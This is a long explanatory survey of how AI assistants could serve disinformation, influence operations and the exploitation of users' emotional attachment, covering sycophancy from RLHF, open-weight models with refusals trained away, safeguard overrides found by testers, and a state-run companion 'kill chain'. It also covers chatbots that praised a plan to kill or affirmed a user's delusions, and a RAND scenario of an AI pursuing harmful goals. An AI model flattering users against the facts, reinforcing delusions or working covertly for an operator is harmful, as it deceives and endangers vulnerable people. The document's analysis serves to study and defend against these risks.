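# AI assistants as tools for disinformation and for exploiting emotional attachment

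## What assistants, disinformation and emotional attachment are

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. An assistant is an LLM trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The best known are ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Assistants can write persuasive falsehoods, and some users come to feel a bond with them. States, propagandists and fraudsters might exploit either or both. How far they can do so depends especially on whether a user feels a bond with the assistant or just has a habit of using it, and on whether the propagandist or the victim is the one using it. Public discussion tends to blur these distinctions.

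### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Building an assistant begins with pre-training, in which a developer feeds a model text from books, websites and other sources. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. In symbols, it minimises the average of −log p(next token | text so far). This quantity does not measure truth or kindness. The model reduces it by learning how people write, including when they comfort a friend or try to defraud someone.

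At this stage the model only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions like it. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, and then on human ratings. Raters see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score r such that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). The probability is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises above B's. The developer then trains the assistant to write replies that score highly. Training on human ratings in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

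Whoever deploys the assistant can add a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation that the user normally never sees. It can set a name, a manner and a list of subjects to avoid. A few paragraphs can determine whether the same model acts as a bank's help desk or as a user's girlfriend. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that this works so well because pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, describes the user as talking "not to the AI itself but to a character". This is a hypothesis from a company describing its own kind of product, but it fits how easily a new prompt produces a new personality.

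The ratings probably account for much of the agreeableness. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues analysed a public set of ratings from Anthropic and found that users tended to prefer responses that matched their beliefs. Affirming a user's view even against the facts or sound judgment is called sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases it when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the high-scoring replies that the model could already give. In an invented example, a model goes along with a user's false statement in 40 out of 100 replies, and 12 of the 20 best-scoring replies are among those 40. Sycophantic replies are then 40% of all replies but 60% of the best-scoring ones, so training the model towards high scores also makes it more sycophantic.

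It is less clear how strongly real ratings push in that direction. Across three sets of ratings, *From Preference Data to Personalization* found the preferred replies only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest differences were often in cases where agreement was appropriate. RLHF is also not the only influence on sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites evidence of sycophancy in models that had only been pre-trained, but also a failure to reproduce it in OpenAI's. It also summarises a comparison of 17 models in which tuning for human preferences increased sycophancy, while greater size and training in reasoning made models more resistant to it. Developers can therefore make a model more or less agreeable, as can anyone else who gains control of how it is trained.

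The appearance of caring comes partly from the text and partly from the reader. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, calls the text's part "emulated empathy", meaning that the model predicts language that will evoke an emotional response, without any human understanding or experience behind it. For the reader's part, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, propose the term "linguistic pareidolia". People perceive a mind behind coherent and responsive language, much as they see faces in clouds. Users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, also credited it with understanding, though philosophers whom Freire and colleagues discuss hold that the impression faded quickly with ELIZA and does not with LLMs. Freire and colleagues add that knowing the other party is a computer may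 not be enough to stop people responding as if it had a mind. Their paper is a conceptual review, not an experiment, but if they are right, people can grow fond of an assistant even when they know what it is.

### LaMDA, GPT-4 and LLaMA

Much of the early writing on misuse concerns three model families of 2022 and 2023. In January 2022, Google described LaMDA, a model built for open-ended conversation. Raters judged, among other things, whether its replies made sense and were safe. Most of the public first heard of it that June, when a Google engineer claimed it was sentient. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and kept its size and training data secret, but published a system card (a developer's account of a model's risks and the tests done on it) that covered disinformation.

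Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights, the values of those parameters, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The leaked model was a text predictor with no training in conversation, but this was a small obstacle. By mid-March, a group at Stanford had trained the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model. The group called the result Alpaca and put the cost at under 600 dollars.

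GPT-4 was a closed model, meaning that it ran on computers OpenAI controlled. The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse some requests, watch for abuse, suspend accounts, and change or withdraw the model for everybody at once. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, loses most of this control. Anyone with a copy can write the system prompt, train away the refusals, and hold conversations that the developer doesn't see. Meta could not recall LLaMA after sharing it. It had shared the model mainly so that researchers without a large company's budget could study one, and it offered the next version for download to almost anyone, including businesses.

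Systems with closed weights are not necessarily secure either. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the AI Security Institute, the UK government's testing body, found ways to override the safeguards of every system it tested. The strength of those safeguards varied hugely with the provider, the type of request and whether the weights were open.

All three families are now obsolete. In December 2026, the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail them by some months. Findings about GPT-4 therefore apply to a far weaker system than the ones a propagandist can download today.

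### Companions, and how many people use them

A companion is an assistant designed or used mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika was designed as one, while ChatGPT becomes one when somebody tells it about their day every night before bed. *AI Companions* (Linthicum et al., 2026) calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category", and JCOTS likewise sees no meaningful distinction for policy between assistants designed as companions and those used as companions.

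This makes companion users hard to count, and survey estimates range from 4% to 33% depending on the question and the people surveyed. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and one in ten used them for emotional support. Only 4%, or roughly ten million people, reported using them for companionship, according to a chart from the same survey, Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). JCOTS gives 14% for the two uses combined, apparently by adding the two figures, which would double-count anyone who does both. Among adults under 30, one in five say they get emotional support from chatbots, according to another chart, Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

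Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports a much larger American figure, 27% of adult internet users. This includes anyone who had used an LLM in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, the most common of which was entertainment (66%). A fifth of the group, or about 5% of adult internet users, had turned to AI when lonely, so the difference between the two surveys is smaller than their headline figures suggest.

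In Britain, the AI Security Institute found that 33% of 2,028 people had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, asked 2,002 adults in December 2025 about companion platforms such as Replika and Character.AI. A fifth had tried one. Of those, nearly a third had used one only once or twice, and 7.6% used one daily, which is about 1.5% of the whole sample. These figures probably overstate use among the British public, because 93% of this online panel had used an LLM, compared with 58% of the public in an Ipsos study they cite.

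A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that a third used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). These users were lonelier than the other respondents, but the survey cannot show whether they turned to AI because they were lonely or became lonelier by using it.

Occasional emotional use is common, in short, and daily companionship is a matter of a few per cent.

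### Attachment, trust and habit

Attachment is an emotional bond with an assistant. People show it by seeking the assistant out, confiding in it and feeling distress at losing it. The AI Security Institute saw signs of it in a Reddit community for users of Character.AI, where negative posts spiked during outages and some users described withdrawal symptoms. Such a forum attracts the keenest users, so the episode is good evidence that these bonds exist but not of how common they are.

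Frequent use of an assistant differs from emotional attachment to it. Somebody can consult one about spreadsheets forty times a day without becoming attached. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) describes a US survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of the teenagers used AI at least weekly in their free time, but only 11% of teenage users enjoyed it "a lot". Asked to name the one platform they could not live without, 4% of all respondents chose ChatGPT.

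Trust, as distinct from emotional attachment, is the belief that an assistant's output is accurate. People trust assistants they would never confide in. Of the adults Enock and Margetts surveyed, 63% trusted LLMs at least somewhat for information about elections, compared with 38% for advice on personal relationships.

The Elon survey asked the same 1,000 people, all companion users in the broad sense, about both trust and attachment. Rainie and Husser (2026) report a margin of error of 3.68 points. Of these users, 46% had complete trust or a lot of trust in the information and advice they got from AI, while 31% thought of it as a friend. If they could no longer discuss personal matters with it, 24% would miss it a lot and 36% would not miss it at all. Confiding did not closely match trust either, since 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people but only 31% had much trust that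 the conversations stayed private. These figures suggest that perhaps 6% of American adults who use the internet are strongly attached to AI, and that a hostile actor who needs only trust could target far more people.

### Disinformation, and four ways an assistant could serve it

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive people. A campaign worker who invents a report that the rival candidate has withdrawn, and posts it the day before the election, is spreading disinformation. A voter who believes the report and forwards it is spreading misinformation, which is false or misleading content shared without intent to deceive.

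An influence operation is a coordinated effort to shift opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind it. If a neighbouring state's intelligence service runs fifty accounts that pose as local residents objecting to a dam, that is an influence operation even if everything they post about the dam is true.

An operator could use an assistant as a ghostwriter for such work, having it draft articles, comments or translations and then publishing them under whatever names suit the purpose. The audience does not interact with the assistant, so emotional attachment plays no part. The operator needs fluent writing at low cost and a model that does not refuse the job, which is a reason to choose one with open weights.

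An assistant could also hold the conversation itself, under a human name. In romance-baiting, a fraudster sends weeks of friendly or romantic messages to lead the victim to a fake investment. This takes a lot of writing, which an assistant might do instead. The victim's attachment is real, but they believe it is to a person, so surveys of attachment to AI are a poor guide to who is at risk.

Someone could also own a companion service or break into one. This is the only one of the four routes that needs people to be attached to an assistant as such, and the users know that they are talking to software and care about it anyway. Whoever controls the service controls the system prompt and perhaps the training, and can read what users have confided. Open-weight models make it cheap to start such a service, but not to attract users.

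The last possibility requires no access to any assistant. Assistants learn from public text, and many search the web before they answer, so an operator can publish falsehoods where training or a search is likely to pick them up. A person then asks an ordinary question of an assistant they have used for years and gets the planted claim in the assistant's usual voice, in an answer that doesn't name the operator.

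## How analysts say hostile actors could exploit attachment

Security analysts who worry about emotional attachment to AI mostly focus on a hostile state that owns a companion service or breaks into one. E-International Relations' *AI Companions and the Threat of Weaponized Synthetic Intimacy* describes a state that offers people a companion to listen to their troubles and works its own version of world events into the conversation. *China Is Treating AI Companions as a National Security Risk* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, urges the US government to assess companion apps for a similar danger. Guillory, Borsky and Guingrich divide the manipulation of a user into six stages.

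These authors don't set out their argument as premises, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Many people form bonds with assistants.
2. People with such a bond disclose more about themselves.
3. They are also easier to influence.
4. A hostile actor can gain control of the conversation, or at least read it.
5. It can do this to large numbers of people without anyone noticing.

If all of this is true, a state could shift opinion across another country through its citizens' AI companions. Targeting a single official requires much less, because only that official's attachment to a companion matters. A spy service that wants blackmail material need only read the conversations. The objections weaken the case for mass influence more than the case for targeting individuals.

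### Bonds and confidences

E-International Relations cites large audiences, such as Character.AI's roughly 20 million monthly users, as evidence that many people bond with assistants. RAND's *Young People Are Asking Chatbots for Help* (2025) reports that about one in eight young Americans, an estimated 5.4 million, use chatbots for mental health advice. But these figures measure use rather than attachment, and the Elon survey suggested that only perhaps 6% of American adults who use the internet are strongly attached to AI. That is still millions of people, which supports a weaker version of the claim. However, they are a scattered minority, and there is no particular reason to expect them to be the undecided voters or army officers whom a hostile state would most like to reach.

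Guillory and colleagues base their argument about disclosure on psychological research into anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to nonhuman things. People who see more of a mind in an AI also tend to trust it more and tell it more. This is a correlation, and loneliness could cause people both to see a mind in an AI and to confide in it. People may also confide in an AI without being attached to it. In the Elon survey, more people had told AI things they would not tell anyone else than said they would miss it a lot.

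Most of what people confide to AI companions is probably worthless to a foreign government for propaganda, but some of it could be useful for espionage. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, lists four classic motives for betraying secrets: money, ideology, compromise and ego. A user might tell a companion about gambling debts, an affair or a promotion that went to a rival, which correspond to money, compromise and ego. Mulligan doesn't discuss companions, but his list helps explain why a spy service would want their transcripts. FDD likewise names the exposure of intimate data to adversaries as a risk in its own right.

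### Does a bond make people easier to influence?

E-International Relations argues that a companion's messages are more persuasive than a stranger's post because they come across as care, in the middle of a conversation about the user's own life. They would also be harder to counter. A user whom a companion has helped through a divorce may refuse to believe that it works for a foreign state, even when shown proof. Correcting the false claim would then not be enough, because the user would also have to give up the relationship.

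The only evidence offered about political content concerns ordinary assistants. When models were asked why America supports Israel, answers from American models focused on shared democratic values and the containment of Iran, those from European models on economic incentives such as arms deals, and those from Chinese models on America's wish to remain a global hegemon. If these answers are typical, models have a national slant. But that slant can exist without a covert operation or an attached user, and the comparison doesn't show whether the answers persuaded anyone who read them.

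Guillory and colleagues describe the process in more detail as a "kill chain". In the military, this term means the sequence of steps an attack has to complete, and a defender can stop the attack by breaking any one of them. Their version is called ATHENA, after the initials of its stages. It begins with Access, when a companion becomes part of somebody's routine. Trust follows as the companion proves reliable and seems to care. Then a Hook, some reward such as affection, makes the user depend on it. In Entice or Enrage, the companion intensifies what the user loves or hates. It then Normalizes a new view of the world, and the user finally takes Actions, which could mean a purchase, a vote or an attack.

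The framework's early stages are believable because they resemble ordinary marketing, as Guillory and colleagues acknowledge, and any successful app gets through them. The security argument depends on the later stages, for which they have a handful of incidents and no measurements. People would also drop out at every stage. If half of those who reached each stage completed it, which is an invented and generous figure, about 16 of every 1,000 people offered the companion would complete all six. That might satisfy an actor who needs one recruit, but one who hopes to change the result of an election would need an enormous audience.

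In an article, Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer (an officer who recruits and handles agents), proposes that case officers consult an AI model before meeting an agent. The model would use what the agency knows about the agent to suggest which words to use, what objections to expect and even how to dress. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, outlined a similar partnership in a 2025 white paper, *The Digital Case Officer*, which Mulligan summarises as a "human-machine team". In Mulligan's proposal, the agent's relationship is with a human case officer and the software only coaches that officer, so the article is not evidence that spies exploit attachment to AI. Mulligan also says that the article makes few claims about current operations and that the views in it are personal.

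On persuasion in general, Mulligan writes that frontier models already rival humans "in specific, bounded settings". He rejects the sceptical argument that using AI will make a message less convincing because people will always be able to tell AI-written language from human language and AI's bad effects will give it a stigma. He thinks it is false that people will always be able to tell the difference. The argument is also harder to apply to AI companions, because their users already know they are talking to an AI.

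Another part of the same article gives a better reason for scepticism. Mulligan imagines a listener, Diane, who hears a speech about whether some claim is true. Part of the speech is correlated with the truth of the claim and part is pure persuasion, but Diane can't separate the two. The larger the share of persuasion, the less she can learn from the speech about whether the claim is true, and the less she should change her mind. People who know that skilful machine persuasion is common should therefore give less weight to whatever reaches them through a screen. Mulligan concludes that people might rationally come to reserve their trust for meetings in person.

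E-International Relations expects attached users to stop discounting instead. The disagreement is about psychology, and neither article tests it. People may also trust an assistant most on topics that involve the least emotion. The British adults Enock and Margetts surveyed were more willing to trust LLMs about elections than about relationships. A propagandist might therefore gain little from users' affection beyond what a plain question-and-answer service would already provide.

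### Getting control without getting caught

A hostile state could launch its own companion app, buy an existing one, hack one or tamper with the model behind it. According to E-International Relations, launching one would probably be cheap because companion apps often run on existing systems such as ChatGPT. But OpenAI could then detect the operation from patterns in the conversations and close the account. The state could avoid this by using an open-weight model, though it would still have to attract users.

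An actor that owns a companion platform already has access to its users. FDD wants American agencies to review these platforms the way the existing Team Telecom process reviews foreign investment in telecommunications. It notes that Chinese companies may offer products abroad without the safeguards that China's new rules on companions require at home. A government with influence over those companies could exploit this gap, though FDD gives no instance of one doing so.

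Stealing transcripts looks like the most practical of these options. The thief doesn't have to build anything or win anyone over, and users have nothing to notice because the companion behaves as before. The theft provides information about people but no way to influence them.

The last premise, that all this could happen widely and in secret, is the weakest. E-International Relations is right that no journalist can listen to what a companion tells one person late at night. But if a companion pushes a line on Ukraine to every user, a journalist who installs the app will get it too. The article also proposes watching for sudden changes in sentiment across a whole service, which assumes that a large campaign would leave traces. An operator could stay hidden longer by slanting the conversation only for selected users, but would reach fewer people. A wide campaign is therefore harder to keep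 secret, though less so if the operator is patient and the slant is slight.

### What has happened and what analysts imagine

The documented harms in this literature come from companies' own products, with no state, terrorist group or fraudster steering the chatbot. FDD cites the suicide of a 14-year-old boy after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, and an inquiry that the US Federal Trade Commission opened in 2025. Guillory and colleagues list a Texas teenager whom a chatbot encouraged to kill his parents, and a man who died on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that he took for a real woman. HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis* adds a gunman at Florida State University who used ChatGPT to plan a shooting in April 2025. He used the assistant as a research tool, which would be misuse whether or not he felt any attachment to it.

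In these analyses, hostile actors appear only in hypothetical scenarios. E-International Relations describes a hypothetical Russian companion that offers mental health support while presenting the war in Ukraine as defence against NATO, and a Chinese one that soothes a user's anxieties while introducing "diverse" perspectives on Taiwan. Guillory and colleagues ask whether an applicant for a high-level security clearance who has fallen in love with a companion is a counterintelligence threat. In another of their scenarios, set in 2028, regulators shut down a popular companion called Helen and her devotees turn violent. FDD warns that companions could draw people into extremism, but neither FDD nor Guillory and colleagues name a terrorist group that has recruited anyone through one.

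A successful operation of this kind would be hard for outsiders to detect, so a lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it might seem that none exist. But it is not evidence that any are under way.

### Jaswant Singh Chail and "Sarai"

The case these writers cite most often is older than ChatGPT. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He wandered the grounds for two hours before police stopped him near Queen Elizabeth's private residence. He told them he had come to kill her, but nobody was hurt.

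Investigators found that Chail had exchanged thousands of messages, many of them sexually explicit, with a Replika companion he called Sarai. According to HSToday, when he told Sarai that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed and that he was different from the others. Transformer, an AI policy publication, citing court records, reports that Chail believed the chatbot was an angel, and that it had promised they would be "united in death". A court psychiatrist found traits of autism, and Chail was isolated and had long found relationships difficult. In October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years, to begin in a psychiatric hospital.

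HSToday claims too much when it calls the case a "perfect example" of the dangers of AI-induced psychosis. Chail said he wanted revenge for the 1919 massacre of Indians by British troops at Amritsar, a motive he did not get from Replika. He had earlier applied for military and police jobs in the hope of getting close to the royal family. The judge found that he had homicidal thoughts, and acted on them, before he became psychotic. A Harvard (2026) interview on the roles a chatbot can play in psychosis puts the case under "co-author", where the chatbot encourages risky actions through a story that develops over time. It keeps "catalyst" for a chatbot that triggers symptoms in somebody with no history of psychotic illness, and warns that this is very hard to prove from media reports.

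The case shows that a companion may praise a plan to kill when a user states it openly, and that a lonely person may take the praise to heart. A single case can't settle whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without Sarai, and this one doesn't show that an outsider could have sent him there. Sarai approved of the plan, but the target, the grievance and the crossbow were Chail's own. A companion that agrees with everything is good at strengthening what a user already believes, but a hostile state would usually want to introduce a new idea, which would require leading the user rather than agreeing with them.

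An operator who could read a service's messages might get round this difficulty by looking for people who already have a useful grievance and then only encouraging them. But a company looking for users in danger could have seen Chail's messages just as easily.

### RAND's study of AI-induced psychosis

In *Manipulating minds*, a 2025 report for the think tank RAND, Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer examine whether an adversary could deliberately cause "AI-induced psychosis", an informal label for cases in which people develop delusions, or sink deeper into existing ones, during long use of a chatbot. The label is not a diagnosis, and *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to it, partly because "induced" raises problems about cause and effect. RAND found that estimates of the scale and the security risk depend largely on how one defines the condition.

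The leading hypothesis is that this happens through a loop in which a user voices a suspicion, the sycophantic chatbot agrees, and the user returns with a stronger version, which the chatbot also accepts. HSToday describes a 56-year-old man in Connecticut with a history of alcoholism and suicidality who called ChatGPT his "best friend". The chatbot agreed with him that his mother was trying to poison him through his car's air conditioning. In August 2025 he killed her and himself.

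Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat* reports that RAND found 49 documented cases and that about half of the people in them had earlier mental health conditions. RAND's summary of *Manipulating Minds* says that most had prior conditions "or delusions". Both can be true if some people were already delusional but had no recognised condition. The cases can't be used to calculate a rate because they aren't a sample of chatbot users, and dramatic stories are more likely to be documented than quiet ones. RAND calls the evidence sparse and uneven, and too weak to estimate scale or cause confidently or to confirm the loop. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of its active users in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency. That figure covers people who were ill for any reason, not only because of a chatbot.

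Larger collections have followed. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) gathered 185 real-world reports. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study at one large medical centre, where 61% of the cases involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. This doesn't contradict RAND, because a person can have a first episode after years of depression or anxiety. But it suggests that a record of past psychosis would be a poor guide to who is vulnerable, both for an employer protecting its staff and for an attacker choosing a victim.

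The 49 cases suggest that chatbots can reinforce delusions in some people, but they are only indirect evidence about weaponisation. RAND bases its conclusions about deliberate attacks on scenario analysis. Its scenarios include accidental reinforcement of delusions, deliberate use by an adversary, and a future AI far more capable than today's that pursues harmful goals of its own. RAND expects accidental cases to be limited in number and not concentrated among people whose jobs affect national security.

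RAND also doubts that an adversary could drive a whole population into delusion. According to Kiplinger's summary of the report, many people are probably not susceptible, and leading AI companies would likely spot a campaign quickly. Beliefs are also hard to turn into actions. People with these delusions more often stop taking medication or withdraw from others than attack anyone, which a state could hardly plan around. Detection is less likely when the victim uses a model that no leading company supervises. Kiplinger says the big fear is that government or military staff will use a tampered Chinese model, perhaps against their employer's rules.

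RAND worries most about attacks on chosen individuals or small groups whose impaired judgment could do damage out of proportion to their number. The most likely targets are senior officials and people close to them. HSToday gives the example of an adversary who cuts an intelligence officer off from friends, surrounds the officer with conspiratorial material on social media and draws them into using AI more and more. RAND recommends training in digital literacy and "cognitive resilience" for high-value and high-risk groups with no known history of psychosis, and mentions military and veterans' programmes.

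RAND writes that there is "little question" that America's adversaries want to achieve psychological effects and would use any tool to do so. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that such an attack would work. The officer in the example would have to be susceptible, use a model the adversary could reach, and keep using it for weeks without colleagues or family noticing anything. Even then, the adversary could not be sure what the officer would come to believe or do as a result. The attack might ruin a career or a marriage without yielding any secrets. A spy service with that much access to an official's private life would probably do better with blackmail.

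## What testers found about emotional attachment, from LaMDA to GPT-4o and since

Google's researchers warned in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT appeared, that people might attribute a personality to a chatbot and that someone might exploit this. Developers at first mentioned such reactions only in passing, but have since begun scoring their models on them. Very little of this testing has involved an adversary.

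### LaMDA and Blake Lemoine

Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) warned in *LaMDA* that people are open to manipulation when they don't know they are talking to software, or when they know but ascribe a personality to it anyway. They also warned that an adversary could have a model imitate how a particular person talks in order to damage that person's reputation, exploit their status or spread misinformation. Google had not run experiments on any of these risks.

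Google's safety ratings were not designed to detect attachment either. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged that the ratings missed harms that build up slowly, such as a user coming to depend on the model. Analysts also tried to provoke unsafe replies, but most found common problems rather than rare ones.

Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, began talking to LaMDA in autumn 2021 to check whether it produced discriminatory or hateful language. Tiku (2022) reported his story in the Washington Post article *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*. During a conversation about religion, Lemoine noticed that LaMDA's replies had turned to its own rights and personhood, and he pursued the subject. Other replies changed his mind about one of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. In April 2022 he sent executives a document called "Is LaMDA Sentient?",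 and Google investigated his claims and rejected them. He also invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee. Google put him on leave, and Bove (2023) reports that it dismissed him that summer for breaching confidentiality by publishing transcripts.

Kahn (2022) reports in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* that AI researchers overwhelmingly thought Lemoine was wrong. The published conversation is weak evidence of sentience. In *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, Lemoine (2022) explains that he and a collaborator combined several sessions into one and edited some of their own questions, though never the replies. LaMDA was also very good at playing whatever part a conversation gave it. After a single greeting written in the voice of Mount Everest, raters judged 91% of its messages consistent with being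 the mountain.

When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered that it did not. Lemoine said this was because she had never treated it like a person, so it assumed she wanted a robot. He was probably right that the replies depended on how she had approached it, but the same explanation applies to the replies he got.

For the question of misuse, Lemoine's reaction matters more than LaMDA's replies. He knew what the program was and still became attached to it. He called it "a sweet kid" and asked colleagues to take good care of it while he was away. He lost his job because he acted on his belief that it was sentient. But he was an unusual tester, an ordained mystic Christian priest who said he had reached his conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team, read a shortened version of his document and saw a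 computer program. Nobody was using LaMDA to influence Lemoine, so the episode doesn't show whether an outsider could have used his attachment for another purpose.

### "This is our last day together"

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, could answer speech in about a third of a second, roughly as fast as a person. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes the model's red-teaming, in which testers try to find harmful behaviour. More than 100 outside testers from 29 countries took part between March and June 2024, and their fields included psychology, persuasion and disinformation. They talked to the model through the iPhone app, as a customer would, only in the last of four phases.

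During early testing of GPT-4o, including red-teaming and internal user testing, OpenAI noticed people using language that "might indicate forming connections with the model". It gives one example, "This is our last day together." OpenAI said such remarks appeared benign and concluded only that it needed to investigate further how the effects might develop over longer periods.

OpenAI doesn't say how many of these remarks there were or give the context for the one it quotes. The speaker may have grown fond of the model, been joking, or just said what people say at the end of a job. Freire and colleagues describe the remarks as "conveying a sense of emotional connection", which is a stronger claim than OpenAI made.

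OpenAI also speculated about the effects of attachment. Users might trust false statements too much if they heard them in a human-sounding voice. Remembering details about a user could make the product more compelling and encourage dependence. People might feel less need for human company, which could help lonely people but harm healthy relationships. OpenAI left these questions for later study, and wrote that it needed more diverse users, along with academic and internal research, to define the risk more concretely.

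The famous remark is an anecdote about attachment, not the result of a test of exploitation. OpenAI describes no trial in which GPT-4o had a hidden aim, or in which anyone checked whether testers who liked the model were easier to deceive. The red-teamers did look at misinformation, fraud and anthropomorphism, but OpenAI lists these as separate categories, and it rated the model's persuasiveness in different tests.

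Red-teaming can show that a behaviour occurs, because one clear example is enough, but not how common it is. If one user in 1,000 becomes attached to a model, a random group of 100 users has about a 90% chance of including no such person (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). Developers also choose red-teamers for their expertise and ask them to look for problems, so some behaviours appear far more often in testing than in ordinary use.

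Red-teaming is even less able to show how a model affects ordinary users. Testers talk to the model for a limited time, as a job, and may have friends and family to go home to, so their experience won't show what happens to someone who talks to it every night for a year. A developer has to study real use to learn how common attachment is, and somebody has to run an experiment to learn what causes it. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) followed up the GPT-4o findings with both kinds of study, including a four-week trial.

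### When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o

The strongest signs of attachment to GPT-4o came from its users, not testers. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT. *Emotional Reliance on AI*, by Cheong, Chen and colleagues, quotes users who mourned GPT-4o as a friend, a therapist or a mother, including one who wrote "I lost my only friend overnight." Others campaigned for its return under the hashtag #Keep4o.

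*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines that campaign. Some users believed that GPT-4o had a stable character, or even a soul, that a newer model could not reproduce. One had a companion called Rui and insisted that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Another compared using the new model to meeting a new person. These users were fully attached to one version of a general assistant that OpenAI had not sold as a companion, and losing it distressed them.

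Neither the campaign nor the Character.AI users' posts about outages can show how common such feelings are. Other research suggests that strong feelings are concentrated among heavy users. According to Cheong and colleagues, OpenAI found that casual users were indifferent to changes in a chatbot's voice or tone, while the most frequent 1% of users wanted its voice and personality to stay the same.

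OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than its predecessor and better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance, so some of what these users missed may have been what OpenAI was trying to reduce. A user who had come to rely on GPT-4o's agreeableness might well experience the change as coldness. A provider's ability to withdraw a model also gives it power over attached users. OpenAI used that power to update a product, but a hostile owner could use the threat of withdrawal to make demands of users. The #Keep4o posts don't show whether users would do anything beyond protesting or paying to keep a model.

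### Tests for emotional reliance

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) defines this as possible signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Enthusiasm alone does not count. When a user says they prefer talking to AI, the model should thank them, say that it can't replace other people and ask what makes talking to it feel easier or better.

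OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week show potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT, far below the roughly 6% of American internet users whom the Elon survey suggested were strongly attached to AI. The two figures are compatible because Elon asked people how they felt, while OpenAI looked for signs of attachment in what they typed during one week, and many people who would miss an assistant never tell it that.

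OpenAI's estimate is also uncertain because signs of attachment are rare. If one user in 1,000 is attached, and a detector finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users, about half the people it flags are not attached. OpenAI acknowledges this and says its figures may change substantially as its methods improve.

The tests measure how the model replies to a user who seems attached, not attachment itself. Another model grades each reply, and the score is the share of replies that do not break OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August version of GPT-5 with an update from October. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) compares new voice models, released in July 2026, with the ones they replaced. The voice comparison uses two sets of prompts, one from recordings that users had agreed to share and one that OpenAI generated artificially.

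| Emotional-reliance test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August and October 2025 | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| GPT-Live-1, prompts from real users | 88% | 82% |
| GPT-Live-1, artificial prompts | 72% | 91% |
| GPT-Live-1 mini, prompts from real users | 78% | 78% |
| GPT-Live-1 mini, artificial prompts | 72% | 89% |

OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. A different model would probably do better on those cases even if it were no better overall, but that can hardly explain all of GPT-5's large improvement. OpenAI also had clinicians compare replies to 507 difficult conversations, and they found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. This is a real gain, but much smaller than the 95% fall in rule-breaking replies on the automated test. The two comparisons used different older models, so one wouldn't expect the results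 to match exactly. Across all the mental health topics, the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies, so there is no undisputed standard for checking a score of 97.6%.

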